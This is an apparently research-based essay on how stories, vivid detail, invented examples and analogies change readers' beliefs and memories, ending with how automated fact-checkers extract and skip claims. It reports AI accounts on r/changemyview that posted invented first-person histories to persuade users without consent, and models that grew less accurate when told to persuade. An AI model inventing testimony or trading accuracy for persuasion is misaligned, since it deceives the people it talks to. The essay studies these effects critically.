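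Oschatz and Marker examined whether the advantage of stories lasts, using 14 studies that tested people immediately after a single story or non-narrative message and again later. Either result was plausible, since an absorbed reader might think less about the arguments and forget them sooner, or might keep thinking about the characters for days. Stories affected attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did at both times. They also affected behaviour more at the later test, although only seven of the comparisons measured behaviour. Stories and non-narrative messages were equally effective at changing beliefs at both times.

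The result for beliefs is the most relevant to explanations, because someone who asks how a vaccine works wants to know what is true. On this evidence, a story changes beliefs about as well as plain exposition does, so a story built around a false fact may well spread it as effectively as a direct statement would.

### How much vividness adds

A writer can make any illustration more vivid with concrete words, a photograph or a testimonial. Language models supply such detail easily. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants. Compared with pallid messages, vivid ones shifted attitudes by *d* = 0.31 and intentions by *d* = 0.39. The attitude result is equivalent to the *r* of 0.15 in the table.

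These figures are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola left out non-significant results when a study did not give the averages and spreads they needed, which removes weak effects more often than strong ones. Of 57 eligible articles, they dropped 30 because they could not get the text or the necessary data. Where an experiment had several levels of vividness, they compared only the highest with the lowest. In three experiments by Amos and Spears on testimonials, the effect on attitudes was larger in smaller samples, rising from 0.37 with 220 participants to 0.96 with 84 and 1.52 with 53 passers-by. Selective publication tends to produce this pattern, though three experiments are too few to prove anything.

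Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. Blondé and Girandola cite an experiment in which a concrete recorded editorial won less agreement than an abstract one, apparently because the vivid material distracted listeners from the argument. They also describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a pallid one, although it changed their own attitudes no more. This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by asking readers how convincing they are, because the readers may only be reporting a common belief that vivid writing persuades.

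### When readers know that a case is unusual

An example can sway people even when they are told it is unrepresentative. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had participants read a vivid story about a person who abused the welfare system. Some were told that this person was typical of welfare recipients, and others that the person was atypical. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook feature on the study, the story made attitudes to welfare less positive in both groups. In a second experiment, participants watched an interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. Their views of guards in general shifted in the same direction, even if they knew he was unusual.

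This evidence suggests that readers would still generalise from an example even if a chatbot labelled it as rare. But it is one team's result from 1980 and deserves less weight than its fame in textbooks suggests. Attitudes are also an indirect measure of generalisation. A reader could, without making a statistical mistake, accept that few recipients cheat and still think worse of a system that lets anyone do so.

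More recent experiments have found that people can take into account how the cases were chosen. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked participants to imagine they were scientists trying to find out which animals on an unexplored island have "plaxium blood". Everyone saw the same 20 small birds, all of which had it. One group learned that the scientists had only enough time and money to sample small birds, and the other that they had sampled only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood. Both groups then judged whether other animals had it too, including a sparrow, a pigeon, an owl, an ostrich, a mouse and a lizard.

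The two groups should give different answers. If the scientists looked only at small birds, the absence of lizards from the sample reveals nothing about lizards. If they screened every kind of animal and got nothing but small birds, other animals probably lack the property. Hayes and colleagues put this in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

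P(h | d, S) ∝ S(d) × P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about which animals have plaxium blood, and d is an observation. P(h) is how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and P(d | h) is how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. The new term is S(d), which is 1 if the method of selection allows that observation to appear and 0 if it doesn't. How surprising the evidence is then depends on which observations remain possible.

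Suppose one hypothesis is that only small birds have plaxium blood, and another is that many animals have it, half of them small birds. If the scientists screen animals for plaxium blood, the second hypothesis gives about a one-in-a-million chance (0.5²⁰) of finding 20 small birds in a row, so the evidence strongly favours the first. If they sample only small birds, both hypotheses predict exactly what the participants saw, so the evidence favours neither.

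People reasoned in the direction the formula requires. In all four experiments, those who knew about the screening generalised less widely than those who knew that only small birds had been eligible. Sample size and category base rates also affected this difference, as the model predicted, and so did explicit counterexamples. In the first experiment, half of the 100 students also saw five animals without plaxium blood. Hayes and colleagues expected these counterexamples to matter most to the students who knew that only small birds had been eligible, since the others could already take the missing animals' absence as a sign that they lacked plaxium blood.

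These findings do not refute Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, because the experiments differ in nearly every respect. Many people have firm opinions about welfare, but none about plaxium blood. The island task also drew attention to how cases were selected by having participants play scientists interpreting a sample, which people reading a magazine story or a chatbot's answer are not asked to do. The island experiments show that people can reason about selection when the task directs them to it, but the welfare experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do so when reading a striking story.

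The inferences also differ. Hayes and colleagues asked how far a property extends to other kinds of animal, whereas the welfare story invites a conclusion about how common something is within one group. A sample selected for having a property cannot show how common that property is, however well the reader reasons. Every bird that passed the screening has plaxium blood, whether all small birds have it or only one in a thousand does. Examples in an explanation are usually selected this way, because the writer, human or machine, looks for cases that fit the claim. Volokh asked ChatGPT for five examples of harassment, so even genuine cases would have shown almost nothing about how often it happens.

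### What a disclaimer can achieve

A disclaimer such as "this case may not be typical" resembles the label that failed in 1980. The island experiments suggest that a writer should instead explain how they chose the case. For example, "I picked this patient because her recovery was unusually fast" gives the reader a reason to discount the speed of her recovery. This is a modest extrapolation, because the participants in those experiments were not reading explanations from a chatbot.

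It may matter when people learn how the examples were selected. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, discuss an experiment by Ransom and colleagues in which people made good use of facts about selection if they learned them before seeing the cases, but much less if they learned them afterwards. One possible reason is that people interpret each case as it arrives and do not reinterpret it later. However, the cases were unfamiliar, such as small rocks from a planet called Sodor. The 2024 experiments used familiar animals and gave a causal explanation of the selection. In the first, people adjusted their conclusions whether the explanation came before or after the sample. In two more, the researchers gave people one of two accounts of the selection, then withdrew it and gave the other, and people based their conclusions on the corrected account.

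Correcting false information only partly removes its influence. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 effects with 6,878 participants, found that corrections substantially reduce belief in misinformation (*d* = 1.14 to 1.33), but that the misinformation still has a large influence afterward (*d* = 0.75 to 1.06). These effects are far larger than those for exemplars, perhaps because participants often start with no view of the events and accept whatever the experimenter tells them. The two sets of effects shouldn't be compared directly, but the lasting influence of misinformation suggests that withdrawing an invented example will not return readers to where they started.

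The influence of misinformation persisted more when people had thought up reasons to support it. An example could encourage this, because readers have to work out for themselves why the case fits the claim. If someone has reasoned that the couple in Leeds must have been disciplined savers, a later note that the couple do not exist would not undo that reasoning.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that a correction works better if it replaces the false explanation with another. In experiments on the continued influence effect, people read, for instance, that terrorists caused a plane crash, and later learn that this was wrong. A bare denial leaves much of the original belief in place, but naming another cause, such as a faulty fuel tank, sharply reduces the belief's influence. For a chatbot's invented case, the correction would explain where the case came from. "ChatGPT made up this accusation because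 the user asked for five examples" should work better than "this accusation is false", though the experiments did not involve AI.

Even a disclaimer that works at first can lose its effect over time. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed studies of messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an unreliable source. Under some conditions, people were more persuaded after a delay than right after reading. The usual explanation is that they remember the message better than the reason to doubt it. The increase was larger when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression, and when the reason for doubt came after the message.

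This is a reason to put the warning first, and the experiment by Ransom and colleagues also supports doing so. Chatbots often end an answer with a general reminder to consult a professional instead. The reminder doesn't identify which example is doubtful or why, so even a reader who remembers it will have trouble applying it.

### Persuasion by language models

Experiments with human-written messages use fixed text, but a chatbot can answer objections and offer another example when one fails to convince. In the largest trial of persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers gave the models different instructions about how to persuade, such as to tell stories or to provide as much factual information and evidence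 as possible.

Telling the models to provide information worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. This agrees with the older finding that the amount of evidence is one of the few choices that reliably affect persuasion. But it also made the models' factual claims less accurate, as the more persuasive methods tended to do, so some of the additional evidence was wrong.

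The trial compared narrative with dense factual argument, and did not isolate the effect of adding an example to a general statement. It therefore does not show that examples persuade less than facts. Storytelling and information were strategies for a whole conversation, and a model that piles up facts can use examples to do it. The claim that a city introduced a policy and saw crime fall, for instance, is both an example and a factual claim that a researcher can check. The trial also measured political opinions, on which most people already have some view. A reader who asks for an explanation of an unfamiliar subject may be less resistant to persuasion.

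An experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview came closer to testing invented examples, but without the participants' consent. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts presented invented personal histories, including those of a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results formally.

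According to a draft the researchers had circulated, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The experiment compared generic comments, comments tailored to the original poster, and comments in the style of the forum. It cannot show how much the invented lives contributed, because no condition kept the argument and removed the false biography. Some of the gap with human commenters may reflect which posts the researchers chose, how quickly the AI replied, or how carefully each comment was written. Deltas are also awarded publicly, in a community that values changing one's mind, and do not necessarily mark a lasting change of belief.

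The experiment does show that a model can produce first-person cases that people accept as testimony in ordinary conversation. As with the couple in Leeds, there was no real person who could deny the stories. Readers also had little chance to discount them, because the arguments came from someone who claimed to have lived through the events, and challenging a stranger's account of being raped is socially harder than checking a statistic.

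## How analogies add conclusions the text never states

The AI accounts on r/changemyview wrote down each false claim about their invented lives, so anyone who doubted a claim could quote it. But an analogy can lead readers to a conclusion the text never states. They infer it from the comparison, and some later remember it as something they read.

### From source to target

Structure mapping is a long-standing account of how this happens. Gentner (1983) introduced it in *Structure-Mapping* to explain why some similarities matter in an analogy and others don't. For example, comparing a battery to a reservoir works because both store energy and release it to power something else. Their differences in size, shape, colour and substance don't weaken the analogy, and it wouldn't help if both tended to be cylindrical.

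Gentner separates attributes, which describe a single object, from relations, which connect two or more. That the sun is yellow is an attribute, and that a planet revolves around the sun is a relation. A *higher-order relation* connects other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. If s₁ and s₂ are objects in the source, and t₁ and t₂ are their partners in the target, the rules for what crosses over are:

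- Drop attributes: A(s₁) does not become A(t₁).
- Try to keep relations: R(s₁, s₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Prefer relations that higher-order relations tie together into a system.

So nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. The last rule, which Gentner calls the *systematicity principle*, explains why people carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter. Mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and orbital motion, in which a change to one affects the others. Temperature is not part of that system.

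The step that matters most for checking comes after a reader has aligned the two cases. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that anything in the source that connects to the shared system but has no counterpart in the target then becomes a *candidate inference* about the target.

Suppose a writer explains that marijuana is illegal and that many people use it anyway, then compares this with Prohibition, the period when the United States banned alcohol. People went on drinking, the writer adds, and the ban led criminal organisations to take over the production and distribution of alcohol. On Gentner's account, a reader would do roughly this:

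1. *Align the cases.* Alcohol goes with marijuana, drinkers go with users, and Prohibition goes with the present ban.
2. *Match the relations.* In both cases a government bans a substance and people use it regardless. The reader ignores attributes, such as the fact that alcohol is a liquid.
3. *Carry over what is left.* One causal fact about alcohol has no partner yet:

CAUSE[BAN(government, alcohol), SUPPLY(criminal organisations, alcohol)]

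The reader copies it and swaps in the new substance:

CAUSE[BAN(government, marijuana), SUPPLY(criminal organisations, marijuana)]

Comparing a marijuana ban to Prohibition invites the reader to conclude that the ban hands the supply to organised crime, though the writer never says so. The conclusion may well be true, but the reader reaches it without using any facts about who sells marijuana. By the same steps, comparing a ban on plastic bags to Prohibition would invite the conclusion that gangs will take over the bag trade.

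Most people would reject that inference because they know something about plastic bags. Gentner describes this evaluation as a separate stage. The inference must fit the mapping and not contradict what the reader already knows about the target, and it should be relevant to the reader's goal, if they have one. But someone who asks for an explanation often knows little about the target, so a bad inference is less likely to contradict anything they know.

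Minervino and Oberholzer (2007) argue in *Falsa memoria de inferencias analógicas* that the constraints on mapping can make an inference plausible but not valid. They give another conclusion that a reader might draw from Prohibition, that legalising marijuana will not increase its use because legalising alcohol did not increase drinking. This could easily be false even if the claim about alcohol were true. The effect on marijuana use depends on such things as the drug's legal price and how many people avoid it only because it is illegal, and we can't learn either from the history of alcohol.

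### Remembering what nobody wrote

Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, used the Prohibition comparison to find out what happens to such inferences in memory. They recruited 48 students, of whom 44 finished. Each student read about one of two public debates, either over legalising marijuana or over using public money for sports stadiums. Some read about three pages of detailed, often contradictory information and arguments for both sides, and the others read one paragraph of basic facts.

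For about half the students, the text ended with an analogy. Readers of the stadium text learned about an ice storm that had cut off power in Quebec the year before, when some generator sellers raised their prices because demand was so high. (Sports teams, likewise, can ask cities for money because they know how much people want a team.) In both debates, the analogy paragraph contained one sentence stating that the two situations could be compared, and the rest described only the source situation. The students had to work out how the situations corresponded, as audiences usually do when politicians use analogies.

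A week later, the students wrote down everything they could remember from the text, as precisely as possible. Blanchette and Dunbar had listed the possible inferences in advance by replacing the terms in each statement about the source with those of the target, much as in the worked case above. Of the 23 students who had read an analogy, 13 (57%) included at least one of these inferences in their account of the text, compared with 5 of the 21 (24%) who had not read one.

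The 24% serves as a baseline because many people already know that criminals sell marijuana, and some will include this in their summary of any text on the subject. The analogy seems to account for the 33-percentage-point difference. The two groups recalled similar numbers of facts (3.96 and 3.48 on average), so the analogy did not just improve memory in general.

Nearly all of the effect came from the long text. Among its readers, 9 of the 12 given the analogy recalled an inference, compared with 3 in the similar-sized group without it. Only 2 of those 12 mentioned the analogy, so most of them recalled a conclusion without mentioning the comparison that produced it. Among students who read the short text with the analogy, more mentioned the analogy (7 of 11) than recalled an inference (4 of 11). The number who recalled an inference was not significantly higher than in the group without the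 analogy (2 of 10).

Blanchette and Dunbar think readers need enough information about the target to draw the inference. They also note that the analogy made up a larger share of the short text, which may have made it easier to remember. If they are right, an analogy at the end of a long, detailed chatbot answer is more likely to leave readers with a conclusion they can't trace than one in a brief reply. But 21 people are too few to establish that the short text had no effect, and the difference for that text was in the same direction.

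Right after reading, every student also had to list arguments for and against a position on the issue. Someone who had just read about Prohibition might well have written that bans enrich criminals, and a week later remembered their own argument as part of the text. The false memory would still have begun with the analogy, but the experiment's results would apply less well to people who only read an answer.

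Blanchette and Dunbar (2002) followed this up with four recognition experiments in *Representational Change and Analogy*. Participants saw sentences from the text mixed with new sentences and unstated inferences, and said which ones they had read. Those who had read an analogy mistook inferences from it for sentences they had read about the target. This happened after different delays, with an unfamiliar topic, and when the source and target had few surface features in common.

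Minervino and Oberholzer report that, in one of the four experiments, people who had already read about the target spent longer than others reading the source statements that could yield an inference. This suggests that readers draw the inference while reading, before any test prompts them to.

Minervino and Oberholzer also cite work by Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen (2005) suggesting that people don't reliably resist inferences they dislike. Participants read a passage about the status of gay people in society, and half then read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handers. The analogy led people to misremember its inferences as statements from the passage, regardless of their prior attitude to gay people. Those with more positive attitudes found the analogy sounder, so people were evaluating it, but this didn't keep its inferences out of their memory of the text.

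### Does the reader believe it?

People can remember a text as making a claim without believing the claim. You might wrongly remember a politician saying that legalisation won't increase drug use, and think the politician was mistaken. In the 1999 experiment, reading an analogy made no significant difference to the students' opinions on the two debates. However, 44 people is a small sample for detecting a modest shift, and Blanchette and Dunbar measured opinions only on the day of reading.

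Their 2002 paper nonetheless suggested that analogies could change people's underlying knowledge of a subject. Minervino and Oberholzer objected that it had shown a change only in how people remember a text. They ran two experiments to tell these changes apart, the first with 120 psychology students and the second with 200.

The students read about a driver, Bruno, who was going slowly through a green light when a bystander accidentally pushed a woman into the road. Bruno's car hit her. Some students then read about Lorenzo, who carried a gun, mistook a young man for an attacker and fired at the pavement to frighten him. The bullet injured the young man. The analogy presents a car as a dangerous object, like a gun, so that whoever brings it into the street is responsible for the harm it causes. The text stated that Lorenzo was responsible and must compensate the young man, but it left readers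 to infer that Bruno was responsible and must compensate the woman.

The control group read the same source statements in a story that was not analogous to the accident. People sometimes "recognise" a sentence just because its wording is familiar, so this design made the wording equally familiar to everyone. After a 15-minute distracting task, the students took a recognition test and then rated their agreement with the inferences from 1 to 5.

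| Experiment | Group | Inferences wrongly recognised | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No analogy | 11% | 2.79 |
| First | Analogy | 43% | 2.86 |
| Second | No analogy | 14% | 2.64 |
| Second | Analogy | 51% | 2.91 |
| Second | Analogy, with inferences written out | 16% | 3.05 |

The false memories appeared again, and they were unrelated to belief. In the first experiment, students' average agreement was 2.86 for inferences they wrongly recognised and 2.79 for those they correctly rejected, a difference that was not significant. In the second, the averages were 2.87 and 2.86. Minervino and Oberholzer conclude that false memory of an inference indicates a changed memory of the text, not a changed belief about the topic.

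That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't mean that analogies leave beliefs unchanged. In the second experiment, both groups that read the analogy agreed with the inferences significantly more than the control group did. The first experiment found no such effect with the same texts, so the evidence on whether comparing Bruno to a gunman makes people blame him is mixed. The experiments do show that, at least for this sort of topic, a memory test can't identify whose mind an analogy has changed.

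The last row of the table is the most useful for thinking about remedies. It covers students who had to write out the three inferences themselves, replacing Lorenzo with Bruno and the gun with the car. Their instructions said that the person telling the gun story obviously wanted to persuade someone that the same statements applied to Bruno. Afterwards, these students rarely thought they had read the inferences in the original text. But their agreement with the inferences was no lower than in the group that had only read the analogy, and if anything slightly higher. Stating an inference seems to help people remember where it came from without making them more sceptical of it.

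Bruno's accident is also an easy case for a reader, since most people have views about cars and blame. Minervino and Oberholzer expected people with their own ideas about a subject to judge an inference independently of who they thought had stated it. They allow that this may not hold when the reader knows nothing about the target. A person who has never heard of electrons can't judge whether electrons circle the nucleus, and may accept the idea only because they think the teacher said so. If they inferred it themselves and falsely remember the teacher saying it, they could trust their own guess as much as they trust the teacher. Neither experiment tested this situation, which resembles that of many people who ask a chatbot to explain something.

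GPT-4o's immune-response analogy may have added a conclusion the text never stated. Students apparently concluded from it that plasma cells recognise the invader. They gave this as a test answer, so they did more than misremember the wording.

### The feeling of having understood

Readers may also carry over a feeling of familiarity from the source of an analogy to its target. Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, showed 76 students 28 sentences about geological concepts, with or without the analogies that textbooks attach to them. On a five-point scale, students rated the concepts as more familiar when the analogy was included (2.90 against 2.03) and expected to understand more of a short text about them (3.24 against 2.62). Without an analogy, they rarely gave a 4 or a 5.

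The students' familiarity ratings for the everyday objects support this explanation. Students who were more familiar with the objects expected to understand more of the geology, but this correlation was clear only when the sentences included the analogies (*r* = 0.53, against a non-significant 0.25 without them). Textbook writers don't always choose familiar comparisons, though. Most students gave the lowest possible familiarity rating to adding ballast to a submarine, so that analogy is unlikely to have made the geology feel much more familiar.

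A higher expectation of understanding is an illusion only if actual understanding doesn't rise with it. *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 61 students rated 37 short statements, such as one explaining that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock. Half the students also read that it rises "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing". Average predicted understanding was 3.45 out of 5 with analogies and 2.96 without. No statement got a lower average rating with its analogy, even though the analogies made the sentences longer and more complicated, which normally lowers such ratings.

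In the second experiment, 54 students read the same statements inside six textbook passages of about 1,000 words each. They predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each topic, then took the tests. This time the analogies didn't change the predictions or improve the test scores. For two topics, weathering and uplift, scores were lower with analogies, by margins at or near the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students overestimated their scores by an average of 1.19 questions out of five, whether or not they had read analogies.

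Griffin and colleagues suggest that the rest of the passage masked the effect, since the statements with analogies made up only about a quarter of the sentences. That is plausible, but students also made different judgments in the two experiments. In the first, they rated how likely they were to understand a text they had not yet seen, and in the second, they predicted how they would do in a test on a text they had just finished. People may be more realistic when predicting their test performance on a text they have already read.

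Either way, the finding for single statements could matter outside the laboratory. Griffin and colleagues point out that students often skim a textbook for its key sentences, which is closer to the first experiment. A student who skims and sees magma compared to salad dressing may decide not to study magma further. People probably read chatbot answers in both ways, and the experiments suggest that the risk is greater for those who skim.

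The analogies in both experiments were brief and came without a mapping, which is how textbooks usually present them. Griffin and colleagues cite Poe and others, who counted 874 analogies in seven widely used textbooks and online resources for introductory geoscience. Of these, 81% had no mapping, so geology students, like the readers of the Prohibition text, mostly have to work it out themselves.

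However, supplying the mapping does not make readers good judges of their own understanding. *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) used fuller analogies, which added an average of 188 words to texts of about 550. One compared the circulation of blood to a city's plumbing. In the first experiment, 83 students read five texts, predicted their score on a test of each, and then took the tests. The analogies raised neither the predictions nor the scores.

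Wiley and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether students could tell which texts they had understood best. To measure this, they correlated each student's five predictions with that student's five scores. A perfect judge would have a correlation of 1, and typical readers in earlier research averaged about 0.27. The effect of the analogies depended on how students said they had made their predictions. Some said they had gone by superficial signs, such as how interesting the text was, and others said they had considered whether they could explain the ideas. When the texts had analogies, the students who went by superficial signs were significantly worse than the others at telling which texts they had understood best.

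This matters because people decide what to reread or ask about next by judging which parts they haven't understood. But the students chose their own methods and described them only after taking the tests. Those who tried to explain the ideas to themselves may have differed from the others in other ways. The result is therefore stronger evidence about who is at risk than about whether changing methods would protect them.

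### What a sentence-by-sentence check misses

A careful fact-checker would approve every sentence in the marijuana passage. Marijuana is illegal in the country concerned, and many people there use it anyway. Criminal organisations did take over much of the alcohol trade during Prohibition. The remaining claim, that the two situations can be compared, is almost impossible to get wrong, since anything can be compared with anything. Yet a reader may conclude that the marijuana ban created the gangs that sell the drug, or that legalisation would get rid of them, and the fact-checker would have looked at no evidence on either claim.

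Checking the same sentences more carefully would not reveal the reader's conclusion, because the evidence for a statement about alcohol comes from the history of alcohol, while the conclusion is about marijuana. To find it, the checker would have to work out how the analogy matches alcohol to marijuana and consider what else a reader might infer. Blanchette and Dunbar's method of swapping terms is one way to begin and requires no special insight, but it worked for them because their source paragraph listed the facts about Prohibition one by one.

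Many analogies are a single sentence, such as "An atom is like the solar system." That sentence contains no statement about planets that a checker could reword to be about electrons. Readers who know that planets orbit the sun may still infer that electrons travel around the nucleus along fixed paths. Psychologists often use this inference as their model of a successful analogy, but physicists gave up planet-like orbits about a century ago. Because the sentence doesn't mention orbits, a checker could find the error only by thinking about what readers know of the solar system.

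Readers also differ in what they infer. In the second Buenos Aires experiment, the researchers highlighted the three source statements and told students exactly how to convert them, but 16 of the 80 still failed to produce the expected inferences. Readers who get no guidance, and no mapping from the writer, must differ more. A checker could not list every conclusion readers might draw from an analogy to a leaking pipe, but could often guess the most tempting ones.

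Asking readers what they learned would reveal some of these conclusions, but wouldn't reliably show where they came from. Most of the students who read the long text with an analogy didn't mention the analogy a week later. If one of them told a fact-checker that an article had blamed the marijuana ban for organised crime, the checker would find no such claim in the article and would probably conclude that the student had misremembered.

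## What automated fact-checkers extract and leave out

A fact-checking program would not catch the student's conclusion about organised crime either. Such programs rarely judge an answer as a whole. They check a list of statements that a language model has drawn from it, and whatever is missing from the list goes unchecked. Most of them work in four steps:

1. *Claim extraction.* A model turns the text into separate statements, such as "Overpaying a mortgage reduces the interest."
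2. *Retrieval.* The program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each statement.
3. *Verification.* A model decides whether the evidence supports the statement.
4. *Scoring.* A formula turns the verdicts into a single number.

Researchers built most automated fact-checkers to compare language models, not to protect readers. The systems differ most in the first step, extracting the statements to check. Some extract nearly every statement in a text, while others leave out whole classes of content, including several kinds of illustration.

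### Extracting nearly everything

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They chose such a small unit because many sentences are only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of them mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. An answer's score is its precision:

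FActScore = supported facts / all extracted facts

By this measure, ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version with an error rate below 2%.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. Explanations fit them less well, especially the one about equal importance. The example of the couple in Leeds might yield three facts (they overpaid every month, they cleared the mortgage, it took nine years), while the general claim about interest yields one. The example would then count three times as much as the claim it illustrates. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a newer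 open-source version, keeps the formula and its assumptions.

In the biographies, facts were less accurate the later they appeared. Explanations usually put examples after the general claim, so the same pattern would make the examples less accurate than the claim. The pattern may not carry over, because one likely reason for it is that biographies open with well-documented facts such as nationality and profession, and explanations have no such fixed order.

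SAFE, a 2024 system by Jerry Wei and colleagues, extends FActScore's method beyond biographies. It reuses the extraction prompt, rewrites vague references such as "he", and checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also filters out claims irrelevant to the question.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tested SAFE's extraction on five texts. SAFE's filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. The rest were tautologies or not claims. One of the wrongly removed claims was that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built between 1232 and 1239. It came from a human-written answer to a question about what the most beautifully decorated castles looked like inside and whether any were especially beautiful. The answer gave Castello Maniace as an example and added that readers could infer little from it about how other castles looked.

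The filter's decision is understandable, since a construction date doesn't describe an interior. But an example's details often relate to the question only through the point they illustrate, so a filter that compares each detail with the question may remove examples more often than direct claims. The test is too small to establish this, because the filter removed only about 13 relevant claims.

### Leaving out what a search cannot settle

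Song and colleagues object that FActScore and SAFE treat every statement as verifiable. They cite an answer that compares betacyanin, a red plant pigment, to a superhero cape. No search result will confirm that analogy, so a system that extracts it will probably mark it unsupported and lower the model's score for a harmless comparison. Song and colleagues also class "examples or hypotheticals" as unverifiable.

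VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and that reliable outside sources could confirm. Its prompt excludes any "story, personal experiences, hypotheticals", along with opinions, advice and instructions, and lists "would be" as a sign of a hypothetical. Biographical, historical and scientific statements are kept, so a case about a named company should be extracted. One sample text in the prompt is an online post about a house guest whose friends ate a couple's wedding cake samples, and the correct output for the marked sentence is "No verifiable claim."

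Three raters each compared 120 pairs of claim lists, one extracted by VeriScore and the other by SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements. One of their complaints about SAFE was that it extracted personal statements such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." But the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, so the result shows that VeriScore follows its own rule well, but not whether the rule is good for readers of explanations.

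VeriScore still extracts claims from ordinary explanations under this rule. It extracted an average of 1.71 claims per sentence from GPT-4's answers to questions on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, compared with 0.03 from GPT-4's fictional stories.

Good evidence also supports the designers' concern about extracting vague statements. Annotators compared 320 extracted claims with up to ten search results each. They found that the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted about 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general to check, such as "Martha had passed away."

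Song and colleagues then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching again. They confirmed one claim and found weak evidence against another. Two were still not specific enough to check, including a claim that archaeologists had found Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". They could not resolve the remaining 11.

Like the example of the couple in Leeds, the one about the archaeologists gives plausible details but no names or date. VeriScore combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single verdict, "unsupported", so if it extracted such a case, it would give an honest report about a real couple the same verdict as an invention. Leaving these cases out avoids penalising honest reports, but it also leaves inventions unchecked.

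This defence works well for private anecdotes and analogies, but less well for calculations. The claim that an extra £100 a month saves £30,000 may be unverifiable by VeriScore's method, which relies on a search engine, but anyone with the payment formula can show that it is false.

VERIFY, the system in *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), sorts content more finely, labeling each unit of an answer as a fact, a claim, an instruction, a data format, a statement about the answer itself, a question or "other". It then checks only the facts and claims, using web search. It has no label for examples or analogies, so their treatment depends on their wording. Code and equations count as data formats, so a worked example written as a formula goes unchecked, though the same result in a plain sentence may count as a fact.

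VERIFY can also label a statement "undecidable" when the evidence is insufficient. It did so in one test where a model described a Debian guidebook as "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, and the evidence included both praise for the book and a complaint that it lacked depth. An anecdote about unnamed people would probably get the same label.

### Keeping the fact and dropping the link

Some systems keep the verifiable part of an illustration. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a three-stage Microsoft system. It first selects sentences with verifiable content and removes any unverifiable content from them, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally splits each sentence into claims.

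Claimify's prompt for the selection stage includes a sentence that calls John, the chief executive of Company X, a notable example of effective leadership. The correct output is "John is the CEO of Company X". Another sentence says that a partnership between two companies illustrates the power of innovation, and the output keeps only the existence of the partnership. In both cases, Claimify keeps the fact about the example and drops the claim about what it shows. A fact-checker could then confirm John's job title without considering whether he leads well, even though the sentence mentioned him for his leadership.

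A practical reason to drop such links is that they often can't be confirmed or refuted, because no single page states the connection. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation. Whether John is a good example of leadership is even harder to check, because it also depends on what counts as good leadership.

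Claimify sometimes keeps an example and drops the general claim it supports. Another sentence in the prompt uses Jane's experience at a networking club to show that industry events can give new ventures visibility. The output includes Jane's experience, including her use of an event to gain visibility, but omits the general claim.

Under a related rule, Claimify usually treats sentences that introduce a list of examples as having no verifiable content. It rejected a statement that many archaeological discoveries this century had changed or challenged our understanding of human history, because the statement was broad and introduced the specific discoveries that followed. Each discovery can still go on to verification after the generalisation is dropped, which is the reverse of the suspicion that illustrations get less scrutiny than direct claims. If the discoveries were real but had changed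 nobody's understanding of history, the answer could still pass.

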